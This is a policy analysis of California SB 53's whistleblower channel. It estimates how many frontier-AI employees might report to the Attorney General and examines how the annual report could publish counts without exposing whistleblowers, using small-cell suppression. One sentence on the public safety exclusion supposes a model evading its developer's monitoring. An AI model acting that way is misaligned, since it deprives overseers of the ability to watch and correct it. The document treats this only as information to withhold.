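People who report misconduct usually tell someone in authority at work, as Ethics Resource Center surveys from 2000 to 2009 found. *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022), a one-page brief by the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, reproduces a later breakdown from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, in which 44% told a supervisor, 27% a manager, 25% an ethics or compliance department and 24% human resources. The shares add up to more than 100% because some people told more than one of these.

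Whistleblowers who report outside their company have usually raised their concerns internally first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, notes that three-quarters of award recipients in the whistleblower program of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had first reported internally. This figure covers only people who went to a regulator, so it can't show what share of all whistleblowers do.

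Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found far more outside reporting. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Half of the first tips went to an external party, as did over 80% of the last tips. Beri and Baker note that their sample contains only successful whistleblowers and leans toward famous ones. Someone who told a manager and got the problem fixed would rarely appear on such a list. Their finding that people move from internal to external reporting over time is more trustworthy, because it matches earlier research that doesn't rely on famous cases.

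None of this gives a rate for a state attorney general, so the last number is a chain of guesses. If a fifth of the people who report anything eventually go outside the company, two-fifths of those choose a government body over a journalist or the public, and two-fifths of that group choose the California Attorney General over a federal agency, OES or another state, then about 3% of people who report anything would go to the Attorney General. The range is 1% to 9% because there is little evidence for each guess.

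### The estimate

| | Illustration | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employees | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| See something reportable in a year | 10% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Tell anybody | 50% | 50% | 60% | 72% |
| Go to the Attorney General | 5% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| **Disclosures a year** | **2.5** | **0.025** | **1.1** | **47** |

The low column works out to one disclosure every 40 years and the high column to almost one a week. Neither is likely, because each would require all four values to be wrong in the same direction.

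A more realistic range lets the errors partly cancel. The middle values could be wrong by a factor of about 4 for the number of employees, 3 for what they see, 1.2 for whether they tell anybody and 3 for where they go. If those factors mark the ends of 90% ranges and the errors are independent, they combine like the sides of a right triangle on a logarithmic scale:

√((ln 4)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 2.1, and e^2.1 ≈ 8.

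Dividing and multiplying the middle estimate by 8 gives a range of about 0.1 to 9 disclosures a year. The average across that range is about 2.4, higher than the middle estimate because a few high possibilities pull it up. If employees act independently, the chance of no disclosures in a given year is a little over one in three, and the chance of ten or more is about one in twenty.

Employees won't act independently, though. When a company's monitoring fails, a whole team sees it, and that team may send several disclosures or none. This makes years with no disclosures and years with many both more likely than calculated. A single bad episode at one developer could produce more disclosures than the rest of the industry does in several years.

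Koch expects similar numbers. Labenz asked him how many insiders would be in a position to raise a grave concern before the "singularity", a hypothetical point of runaway AI progress. Koch said it could be in the dozens, depending on how soon that point comes. If that means 40 people over five years, there would be eight a year worldwide across all reporting routes, and the California Attorney General would hear from only some of them.

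### What insiders think of telling the government

The most direct evidence about frontier company staff is a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. According to Ganz and Koch, every respondent was either "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

Neither their article nor AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, which quotes preliminary results, gives the number of respondents. That number greatly affects how much the results can show about the whole group. If 10 randomly chosen people all give the same answer, as many as a quarter of the whole group could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 people, the limit falls to about 3%.

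The respondents were not a random sample either. Koch said in the interview that the initiative sent dedicated links for each company through its own network and also publicly called for responses. The survey collected no names. People who know a whistleblowing charity, or who take the time to answer its survey, may well be more worried and more skeptical than their colleagues.

The question also asked about "the government" in general. The initiative was already citing results when the state's expert working group published its recommendations, before SB 53 became law, so at least some respondents answered without the Act or the Attorney General's new AI staff in mind. And the question combines doubt that officials would understand a concern with doubt that they would act on it, though an employee could have only the second doubt.

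Even with these limits, a unanimous answer is a bad sign for the fourth number in the estimate, because the people who chose to respond are the most likely to be thinking about whistleblowing. One insider, as the initiative rephrased it, would not try to reach a regulator without knowing the right person or agency. Over 90% of respondents could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers. Koch also said that 55% did not know about the internal whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have.

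A newer survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, developed with Coventry University, may provide better figures. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about barriers to speaking up and the choice of channel. It also includes questions that only industry insiders should be able to answer, to filter out impostors.

### What keeps the number down

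SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI. Financial incentives played some part in 27% of the cases they studied, although rewards were rarely available, and at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. The lack of a reward probably matters less than it seems, because SB 53's penalties are low. An award on the same terms as the SEC's would be $100,000 to $300,000 for the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. According to the initiative, employees at these companies often earn medium-to-high six figures, so even $300,000 would be less than a year's pay for many of them.

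The risk to their careers is much larger. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample faced retaliation, and the career prospects of 43% to 57% suffered. The 2018 workplace survey found that 44% of ordinary employees who reported misconduct experienced retaliation, twice the share in 2013. The fine of up to $10,000 does little to discourage retaliation, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

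Frontier AI is also a small field, where a former colleague may be the next hiring manager. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired as co-lead of its Ethical AI team, said in a 2023 interview that she had feared she would never work in tech again, according to the San Francisco Public Press. LawAI adds that couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI, and SB 53 doesn't protect a whistleblower's spouse from retaliation. On a team of three, a manager may quickly work out who made a disclosure.

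Nondisclosure terms affect employees' expectations more than their legal position. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from taking a qualifying concern to the Attorney General. But employees may not know this, and past industry practice gave them reason for caution. OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a policy that The Information reports it has since removed. The Public Press notes that SB 53 does not specifically address companies taking back equity. Doing so as punishment for a protected disclosure would probably count as retaliation, but no court has ruled on this.

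Internal channels can reduce the number of disclosures by solving problems before employees go to the state, or increase it by failing to solve them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found that in most of the cases it collected, people raised their concerns internally first, and that external reporting usually followed an internal failure. OpenAI widened its whistleblowing policy in January 2026, and the Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Before the change, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint.

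### What pushes it up

The notices that developers must give their covered employees could do more than anything else to raise the number of disclosures, but only if people read them. Anyone who does should at least learn whom to call, which addresses the ignorance that the survey found. The initiative would also require testing a random sample of staff, 90% of whom would have to answer 80% of the questions correctly.

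The law also makes it easier to win a retaliation case. An employee must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to, say, a dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The initiative objects that the first step is still hard for someone who can't see the company's internal messages, and that other jurisdictions put the whole burden on the employer.

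The prospect of recovering attorney's fees should make lawyers more willing to take these cases. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. An appeal does not suspend such an order. Temporary relief matters because retaliation cases can outlast a person's savings. Koch mentioned a dispute between Apple and a former employee, Ashley Gjøvik, that he thought had lasted over five years.

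These remedies help people who have already suffered retaliation. Most potential whistleblowers would rather avoid retaliation, so the remedies will probably affect the number of disclosures less than the notices do.

Alarm among staff could outweigh all of this. According to the initiative's collection of cases, OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in under two years, and safety evaluations for flagship models shrank from months to days. Employees who believe their company is cutting corners on a dangerous technology may take personal risks that they would not take to report expenses fraud. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the seriousness of the problem among the factors that influence whistleblowing, along with confidence that the organization will address it.

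New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has publicly asked workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, a legal briefing for companies, predicts that whistleblowing will increase as a result, including among former employees and contractors. The campaign could increase disclosures to California by making it seem normal for AI workers to contact a state attorney general, or it could divert disclosures to New York, though an employee could contact both offices.

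The middle value of 3% for the last step is probably too high for 2026. Beri and Baker note that other whistleblower programs have started slowly, possibly because few people knew about them. If the first-year share were half as large, the estimate would fall to about one disclosure every two years.

### Speaking publicly instead

The best-known concerns from AI employees have mostly been raised in public. In June 2024, William Saunders and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calling for an end to practices that discourage whistleblowing. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource* describes a collection of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from frontier AI and large technology companies. The Attorney General's annual report wouldn't count statements made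 only to the public or the press.

Going public has advantages for whistleblowers. An open letter lets several people share the risk, and experts can respond to its arguments within hours. The writers can also see whether anything changes. According to Labenz, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after Daniel Kokotajlo and others revealed its exit agreements.

A confidential disclosure offers much less feedback. SB 53 requires monthly updates for internal disclosures but has no equivalent requirement for the Attorney General's office. By contrast, the European Union's whistleblowing directive requires an acknowledgment within seven days and feedback within three months. People who act from conscience tend to care what happens after they disclose, and the initiative warns that silence may drive them to go public.

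The confidential route is better for evidence. The Attorney General can sue over a broken framework, and an employee can give the office details that would be illegal or dangerous to publish. SB 53 protects that employee against retaliation but doesn't explicitly protect anyone who tells a journalist the same thing, even when harm is imminent. The European directive protects public disclosure in some cases where other channels have failed. The initiative's collection includes successes by both routes. One insider's testimony shaped two online safety laws, one in the EU and one in the UK. Another insider's safety reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles.

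Employees can both speak publicly and report to the Attorney General, and under SB 53 the order matters less than in finance. Koch noted that someone who publishes information before reporting it to the SEC may lose the right to an award. California pays no award, so employees don't forfeit one by speaking publicly first.

Public warnings are a poor guide to the number of disclosures. Many come from people who have left their companies, and the law may not cover them. Others are about the whole industry and don't identify a specific danger at one developer or a broken transparency rule. *Right to Warn*, for example, raised the possibility of human extinction. Dozens of AI researchers could publicly voice alarm in a year when the annual report counts one disclosure or none.

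## What can the report say without exposing the whistleblower?

The annual report can almost certainly give the number of disclosures across the whole industry without exposing anyone. A breakdown by developer or by subject is much riskier, because the yearly count will probably be in single digits and some of the teams involved have only a few members. SB 53 lists the kinds of information the Attorney General must leave out, but sets no minimum count for publishing a figure and no method for hiding small numbers, so the office will have to choose its own.

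### The six exclusions

The California Legislature barred the Attorney General from including anything in the report that "would compromise" one of five interests, or that another law prohibits. "Would" is a stricter test than "could", so a remote possibility of harm shouldn't be enough to keep information out.

The exclusion for trade secrets protects information such as an unpublished training method or the design of an internal safety test. An employee who says that her company skipped a test may have to describe the test, and the office would have to leave that description out of its report. It could still report that a developer had skipped a test its framework required, since the framework is public. The exclusion should remove very little from the annual report, because a count reveals no trade secrets. It may also make companies more comfortable with whistleblowing. Bullock and Arnold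 (2025), commenting on the draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued that secure government handling of disclosures lowers the risk of trade secrets leaking to competitors.

The cybersecurity exclusion matters most for disclosures about model weights. A description of how a company fails to protect its weights is close to instructions for stealing them. The office would have to omit the details and probably the company's name, since attackers could use the name to choose a target. The office has less reason to omit this information once the company has fixed the problem.

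The exclusion for employee confidentiality protects "a covered employee", who need not be the person who made the disclosure. If a safety researcher accuses a colleague of approving a model that failed a test, the colleague may be a covered employee too. The exclusion doesn't protect an executive who isn't a covered employee. It applies to any information that would compromise confidentiality, including indirect clues as well as names, and it is the only exclusion that could plausibly keep a bare number out of the report. The corresponding list for the OES summary of incidents has no such exclusion, which is a disadvantage for an employee who goes to OES instead.

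The public safety exclusion would justify leaving out the prompts that make a model help with a weapon, or the method a model used to evade its developer's monitoring. It is less clear whether the office could use the exclusion to hide that a danger exists at all. Officials might reasonably want silence during an emergency, but the exclusion fits the details of a danger much better than its existence, because lawmakers can't respond to a danger they haven't heard of.

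National security overlaps with public safety and cybersecurity. It could cover a foreign government's theft of model weights or a model's ability to help design a biological weapon. It could also cover the federal government's use of a model, though few disclosures about that would qualify, because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Attorney General may have to ask a federal agency what is sensitive, and the agency might answer cautiously.

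The exclusion for information that other laws prohibit disclosing covers classified material, sealed court records, and information protected by California's Information Practices Act, which limits what state agencies can reveal about individuals. According to the *Data De-Identification Guidelines (DDG)* (2025), a privacy manual from the California Health and Human Services Agency, personal information under that Act includes "statements made by, or attributed to, the individual". Quoting a disclosure could therefore release personal information if a reader could tell from the words who wrote them.

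The Legislature included no exclusion for a company's reputation or for a pending investigation. To keep an investigation confidential, the Attorney General must rely on one of the six exclusions.

Readers may not be able to tell how much the office has left out. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the full version for five years. The Legislature placed no such duty on the Attorney General. A very short annual report could mean that there were few disclosures or that the office applied the exclusions broadly.

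### May the Attorney General name the developer?

SB 53 requires "anonymized" information but doesn't specify whose identity the Attorney General must hide. Two details in the text suggest that the word covers companies.

Two parts of the Act suggest that "anonymized" protects developers as well as employees. First, the provision for the OES summary of incidents uses the same phrase, "anonymized and aggregated information". Developers file most of those incident reports, so if "anonymized" hides the identity of whoever filed a report, in the OES summary it mainly hides developers. Courts usually assume that a phrase means the same thing throughout an Act. Second, the Attorney General's list of exclusions mentions the employee's confidentiality separately, which would add little if "anonymized" protected only employees. The bill's history also supports this reading, since the committee that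 proposed the yearly report in July 2025 expected it not to reveal the developer concerned.

There is a reasonable case for naming developers, however. The exclusions protect a developer's trade secrets and cybersecurity but not its name, which legislators could easily have added. The Act's findings connect transparency with accountability, and courts must construe the Act liberally to carry out its purposes. A count for each named company would also still be aggregated, at least if it covered several disclosures.

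The better reading is that the annual report should leave out developers' names, but this may not hide the developers very well. Only a large frontier developer can break the framework rules, so a reader who sees "four disclosures about breaches of a framework" has only a short list of companies to consider.

The restriction also applies only to the annual report. The Attorney General can name a company in a press release, and must name it to sue it. If the annual report mentioned that one disclosure had led to a lawsuit, and the office had filed only one lawsuit under SB 53, anyone could match the disclosure to the lawsuit.

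### What the hotline law protects

Labor Code section 1102.7 is the only provision that expressly protects the employer's name, but it probably doesn't stop the Attorney General from naming a developer in the annual report. It applies to calls, not to letters or meetings with investigators. Its protection also ends with the "initial review" of the call, while the annual report covers disclosures that the office has already reviewed. The initial review is either the review that qualifies a disclosure for the count or an earlier stage, so the duty to protect the employer's name ends by the time the disclosure is counted.

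SB 53's exclusion then covers the caller's own identity, with no end date. Luskin notes that this is the Act's only mention of confidentiality for covered employees. LawAI complains that the channels to the Attorney General and OES have no anonymity or confidentiality requirements. That is slightly overstated for hotline calls, but fair for letters and for whatever happens after the initial review.

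The gap is most serious when the Attorney General forwards an individual disclosure to legislators, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The office must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list doesn't include the employee's confidentiality. SB 53 therefore protects a whistleblower more firmly in a published summary than when the office forwards the full disclosure.

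### What the employer already knows

A line such as "one disclosure about weapons testing" may help the developer that runs the tests identify the whistleblower, even though an outsider learns almost nothing from it. The developer knows who designed the tests, who could open the results, who argued about them in a meeting and who resigned a month later.

The usual tests for anonymity depend on who is likely to read the data. Under the federal health privacy rules that CalHHS quotes, an expert must find a "very small" risk that "an anticipated recipient" could identify someone by combining the data with other reasonably available information. The Attorney General has to post the annual report on a website, so every developer is an anticipated recipient, and each can easily consult its own personnel files. A table could therefore pose a very small risk of identification by the public but a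 larger risk of identification by the employer.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a similar approach. Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* recommends starting with a "motivated intruder" test, which asks whether a determined person could identify somebody from the data. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says organizations should imagine a reasonably competent person with access to the internet, libraries and public documents, who may also ask people who know more. An employer is much better equipped, because it already employs people who know more and can usually search its staff's work messages.

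Suppose a developer has 40 covered employees and learns that one of them went to the Attorney General. With no other information, it has a 1 in 40 chance of guessing which one. If it also learns the subject of the disclosure, and only three of the employees worked on that subject, the chance rises to 1 in 3.

An internal complaint can raise the chance of identification further. Suppose one of the three had already raised the same problem with a manager, and the company thinks this makes her ten times as likely as either colleague to have gone to the state. The company would then put the chance that she is the source at 10 / (10 + 1 + 1), or 83%. This is realistic because most whistleblowers raise their concerns internally first, and a large developer's directors see those complaints every quarter. Even complaining anonymously may not protect her, since LawAI expects companies to be able to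 work out who made an anonymous complaint, especially if only covered employees can use the internal channel. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the person.

The risk of exposure depends on the number of disclosures divided by the number of people the employer thinks could have made them, so a higher count doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. If two of the three people on a team made disclosures, each member has a two in three chance of being a source in the employer's eyes. If all three did, a count of three exposes them all.

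A wrong guess also does harm. An employer with a 1 in 3 chance of being right will probably be wrong, and may punish somebody who never contacted the state. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information, so that person might struggle to claim its protection.

Employers will usually have better clues to a whistleblower's identity than the annual report, though. If the Attorney General investigates, the office will have to ask the company for documents, and a request for the records of a particular test is more revealing than any table in the report. Careful wording in the report therefore most helps employees whose disclosures the office reviewed but didn't pursue, because their employers may have no other sign that anyone spoke to the state.

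The office will also find it hard to judge the risk of exposure in a particular case, because it would need to know how many people at the company could have known what the whistleblower knew. Asking the company would reveal that someone had made a disclosure. The whistleblower could answer, but not if she called anonymously and left no way to reach her.

### Minimum counts

Health agencies have dealt with small counts for much longer than AI regulators have. Their standard method is small-cell suppression, withholding any count low enough to identify someone. The CalHHS guidelines apply to the departments of the state's health agency and not to the Attorney General, but the office could use them as a detailed California model.

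Under those guidelines, a department first asks whether its data reveal personal characteristics, directly or indirectly. If they do, and any count comes from fewer than 11 people or from a population of fewer than 20,000, the department must assess the risk and, where necessary, hide or blur the numbers. CalHHS doesn't exempt reports that a statute requires, so the department must still remove whatever could identify people unless the law expressly demands personal characteristics.

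A count of disclosures can reveal personal characteristics even if it lists none, so it may still need this treatment. In CalHHS's example, the number of mental illness cases at a general hospital reveals nothing about the patients, but the same number at a children's hospital reveals that they are children. Similarly, a total for the whole industry shows only that the whistleblowers work on risk at a frontier developer, while a count of disclosures about biological weapons tests suggests that they work on biology.

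The federal rule, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) imposes on researchers who use its data, is stricter in form. According to ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), researchers may not publish any count from 1 to 10, or any figures from which a reader could calculate such a count, but they may publish a zero.

The CMS threshold of eleven is a convention, and other agencies use slightly different ones. The Arkansas Department of Health's *ADH Small Numbers Standards* (2025) and the Illinois Department of Public Health's *Aggregate Data Suppression Policy* (2025) both restrict counts from 1 to 9, so either state could publish a count of ten, which the CMS rule would suppress. All three rules, applied strictly, would suppress a count of nine.

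The population test is even harder to meet. Earlier estimates put the total number of covered employees at all frontier developers between 250 and 4,000, far below the 20,000 threshold. Any table about them would fail the initial CalHHS check, no matter how many disclosures it contained.

### A made-up year with nine disclosures

In a hypothetical example, the Attorney General reviews nine single-subject disclosures in 2026 from employees of three developers.

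| | Breach of framework | Misleading statement | Unreported incident | Catastrophic risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Developer B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Developer C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **2** | **1** | **2** | **9** |

The full table would be dangerous to publish even with letters in place of names. The letters would hide the companies from the public, but Developer B would still recognize itself in the third column, because it knows that it had an incident and didn't report it. Perhaps a dozen people knew about the incident, so the company would have few people to suspect.

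If the office suppressed small counts with a threshold of 11, it would replace every number from 1 to 10 with a symbol. That would remove the total of nine and every figure in the table except the zeros.

In a table this sparse, visible zeros would help reveal what the office has hidden, even though leaving them visible is standard practice. CalHHS reasons that nobody can identify a person from an event that didn't happen. But Developer C's row would show three zeros and two symbols, from which C could tell that at least one of its employees had disclosed a misleading statement. To prevent this, the office would have to drop the rows for individual developers and leave only the bottom row.

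Hiding a single number often fails because readers can work it out by subtraction. If the bottom row showed the total of nine and hid only the unreported incident, anyone could calculate that 9 − 4 − 2 − 2 = 1. In a ResDAC example with 2,690 patients, the hidden number, 6, can be found by subtracting the other age groups from the total. Complementary suppression prevents this by hiding a second number as well, even if that number is large enough to publish.

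Readers who know the rule for hiding numbers can sometimes recover several at once. In one CalHHS example, three hidden counts add up to 30, so a reader who knows that each is below 11 can work out that each is 10.

CalHHS therefore requires departments to hide another number whenever the hidden ones add up to less than 11. In this example, the Attorney General could never satisfy that rule while publishing the total, because the hidden numbers can't add up to more than nine.

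The office could merge subjects into broader categories. ResDAC, for example, combines 94 patients aged 80 to 84 with 6 aged 85 and over to get a group of 100, which can be published. The Attorney General could combine the three kinds of violation into one category of seven disclosures and keep the two about catastrophic risk separate. But seven and two are both below 11, and so is the total of nine.

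Merging categories helps protect a whistleblower from an employer, even when the merged category doesn't meet the threshold. Only a few people may know about an unreported incident, but dozens might know of some violation of the transparency rules. With the merged category, Developer B could no longer tell from the annual report that the state had heard about its incident.

A range is the simplest substitute for a hidden total. If the report gave "between 1 and 10 disclosures," lawmakers would know that somebody came forward. They could infer the same from a symbol in place of the total, if they knew that a total of zero would appear as zero.

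Percentages can reveal more than the counts they replace. ResDAC shows that if one table lists 200 patients and another shows that 4% of them have late-stage cancer, the reader can work out that there are eight. The risk is greater with small totals. If the annual report gave the total number of disclosures as a range of 1 to 10 and added that 44% concerned breaches of a framework, the reader could infer that there were four such disclosures out of nine, because no other fraction with a denominator of 10 or less rounds to 44%. CalHHS recommends rounded percentages in certain tables, but warns that the method fails if the total is below 1,100.

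The office could wait and pool several years into one figure, a method that CalHHS also suggests for small groups. Nine disclosures in 2026 and five in 2027 would add up to 14, which the office could publish. But nine in one year would be unusually many, and at the rate of about one a year estimated earlier, the total would take around a decade to reach 11. The first annual report also has no earlier year to pool with. And SB 53 requires information about the disclosures reviewed since the preceding report, so a pooled figure can accompany a yearly range but doesn't clearly replace it.

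### Subtracting one report from another

Pooling creates a new problem if the periods overlap. Suppose the January 2028 report gives a total of 14 disclosures for 2026 and 2027, and the January 2029 report gives 15 for 2026 to 2028. Both figures are above the threshold, but a reader can subtract one from the other and learn that the office reviewed exactly one disclosure in 2028. If both reports also broke the totals down by subject, the reader could learn the subject of that disclosure too.

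A moving window has a similar weakness. If the office published totals for 2026 to 2028 and then for 2027 to 2029, the difference would be the count for 2029 minus the count for 2026. Anyone who knew the 2026 count could calculate the 2029 count. The office can avoid this by using periods that don't overlap, such as 2026 to 2028 and then 2029 to 2031, and giving only ranges in the years between published totals.

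Readers can do the same subtraction with documents unrelated to the annual report. The CMS rule forbids researchers to publish tables that are safe separately but reveal a small count in combination, and the Attorney General's office would need to watch for this too. CalHHS tells departments to check budget documents when the figures in them are derived from numbers of people. If the California Department of Justice asked legislators for more staff and mentioned how many AI disclosures it had handled, the range in the annual report would no longer protect whistleblowers.

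A whistleblower who goes public can make another easier to identify. Suppose the annual report shows two disclosures about catastrophic risk, and an employee of Developer A later says publicly that she made one of them. Developer A then knows that someone else made the other. If no other company had a model that raised such concerns that year, Developer A can look for that person among her colleagues.

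### Would the office really have to withhold the total?

A strict threshold of 11 would remove the total of nine, but CalHHS doesn't apply its threshold that strictly to most data. A department that fails the initial check can add up risk points, and may publish without hiding anything if the score is 12 or less. The guidelines don't mention whistleblowers, but the scoring works roughly as follows if one treats covered employees as a population of 4,000 or fewer:

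| | Total of nine only | Counts by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest count is below 11 | +7 | +7 |
| Population of 4,000 or fewer | +7 | +7 |
| One year of data | 0 | 0 |
| Other variables in the table | −5 | +1 |
| **Score** | **9** | **15** |

Under this method, the office could publish the total but would have to withhold the breakdown by subject, which might score even higher because CalHHS can add points for the subject itself. The total gets a 5-point reduction because it is at least five and the table contains no other variable. A total of three or four gets a 3-point reduction and scores 11, which still passes. A total of one or two gets no reduction and scores 14, so the office would have to withhold it. In a year with any disclosures, the total is most likely to be one or two.

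CalHHS makes exceptions for groups that face special danger, including crime victims, people with substance use disorders and patients who have had an abortion. Departments must hide counts from 1 to 10 for these groups, whatever the score. One reason is that police and court records may already make people in some of these groups easy to find. For abortion patients, CalHHS says law enforcement might use the data. Whistleblowers aren't on the list, but someone may be looking for them too, so the Attorney General could reasonably argue for following the same strict rule.

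The report can probably publish the exact total, since it is hard to see how that "would compromise" anyone's confidentiality if a range would not. If the three developers have 40 covered employees each, nine disclosures among 120 people mean an average chance of 7.5% that any one of them is a source. Replacing the nine with "between 1 and 10" gives an employer a range of 0.8% to 8.3%, which is almost as informative about any individual.

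SB 53 also requires the report to include information about the disclosures. The exclusions limit what the Attorney General can put in it, but the office must still produce a report, and one that withheld even a range would barely meet that duty.

The same reasoning applies to a total of one, even though the CalHHS scoring would hide it. If there is one disclosure among 120 people, each has a less than 1% chance of being the source, because no employer can tell from the number whether the source is on its own staff. That changes if the annual report also gives the subject of the disclosure. A company that knows it is the only one with that problem can rule out the other 80 people and start with the three who worked on it.

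## What can a handful of disclosures show about noncompliance?

A yearly total in single digits can show that somebody came forward, but lawmakers could learn almost nothing from it about how often developers break SB 53. They would need a much larger total, or facts about individual cases, to judge whether the industry generally follows the law.

### What would count as a pattern

SB 53 doesn't mention patterns of noncompliance, so anyone looking for one in the annual report has to define it first. A testable definition is two or more separate breaches of the same duty within a set period, by one developer or several. Two accounts of the same event would not count as separate breaches.

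It matters whether one company or several broke the rule. A developer that breaks the same rule three times probably has managers who tolerate it, and the Attorney General can sue. If three developers each break the same rule once, the rule may be unclear, or too expensive to follow while competitors ignore it, and lawmakers may need to change it.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the Act, lists four kinds of violation for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow the company's own frontier AI framework. Disclosures matter least for missing documents, since anyone can check whether a company has published a transparency report, and OES should know whether it has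 received a company's risk summaries. The other three kinds are mostly hidden from outsiders.

Failing to follow a framework is too broad a category for finding patterns, because a framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the response to critical safety incidents. If one company skips an outside assessment and another leaves its weights exposed, both have broken their frameworks, but they don't share a problem. Comparing breaches subject by subject makes more sense.

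Even then, matches can arise by chance. If three unrelated breaches are equally likely to concern any of the ten subjects, the chance that at least two concern the same one is 1 − (10 × 9 × 8) / 10³ = 28%. With five breaches it is 70%. If three breaches are spread at random over three developers and ten subjects, the chance that at least two concern the same subject at the same developer is about 10%. Two matching breaches meet the definition, but they are only weak evidence of a common cause.

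### What a zero can mean

If developers commit ten violations in a year and each has a 5% chance of leading to a disclosure, the chance that the Attorney General receives no disclosures about them is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

A figure of 5% is in line with the earlier estimates, which give each witness a 1.8% chance (60% × 3%) of making a disclosure. With three witnesses, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.982³, or about 5%. But those estimates were rough, and what a report of zero disclosures implies about noncompliance depends heavily on them.

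| Chance that a violation leads to a disclosure | Chance of no disclosures after ten violations | Violations needed to push the chance of a zero below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |

Working with rates gives a similar answer. If disclosures arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year without any is e^−λ, which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. At the 95% confidence level, a year with no disclosures is therefore consistent with any average rate up to about three a year, nearly three times the middle estimate of 1.1.

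A report of zero disclosures is still some evidence that violations are rare. If each violation again has a 5% chance of being disclosed, an industry that commits two violations a year would have no disclosures 90% of the time, and one that commits 20 would have none 36% of the time. A zero should therefore multiply a reader's odds in favor of the cleaner industry by about 2.5, and five zeros in a row should multiply them by about 100. But this assumes that the chance of disclosure is 5%. If employees don't know about the hotline or don't trust it, the chance may be close to nothing every year, and five empty reports would be hardly more reassuring than one.

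Companies that run their own whistleblowing channels also have difficulty interpreting low numbers of disclosures. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, collected answers from 134 companies about the year to June 2025. Thirty had received no disclosures, including six with more than 2,500 employees. ASIC suggested several harmless explanations, such as a company's small size or managers who resolve problems early. It also told companies with few or no disclosures to ask whether staff know about the channel, trust it and can use it easily, and whether disclosures are recorded correctly.

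The Australian data suggest that employees use a disclosure channel much more when they know about it. Among companies with 5,000 or more employees, the median was 0.45 disclosures per 100 employees where staff received recurring training about the channel, 0.19 where they received it only on joining, and 0.05 where they received none. Among companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the median was 0.15 where the company had a dedicated webpage for disclosures and zero where it didn't. These are correlations in self-reported data, and companies that train their staff probably encourage them to speak up in other ways too.

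Kyle Welch, a George Washington University professor who studies hotlines, went further in Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*, an interview for company directors. He said that a region with no reports has problems and that the company should send its auditors there. He pointed out that a company can easily cut its number of reports by changing the hotline's phone number and telling nobody. His advice makes sense for a multinational with tens of thousands of employees, where a complete absence of complaints would be strange. It doesn't apply to a state office to which perhaps 1,000 covered employees can report, because a year with no reports would be ordinary.

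Testing the Attorney General's hotline directly would help more than studying the number of disclosures it receives. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 firms with four different inquiries about alleged misconduct to see how they responded. A similar test could show whether someone with a concern about an AI model reaches a person who knows how to handle it.

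### Reading a rise or a fall

Suppose the annual report shows that disclosures more than doubled, from three in one year to seven in the next. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, each of the ten disclosures is equally likely to have come in either year, so the chance of seven or more coming in the second year is 176/1,024, or 17%. The chance of an increase or decrease at least this large is 34%, a two-sided p-value of 0.34. Researchers conventionally treat a change as significant only when the p-value is below 0.05.

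The next count has to be surprisingly high to pass that test:

| Disclosures in the first year | Fewest in the second year for a significant rise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 21 |

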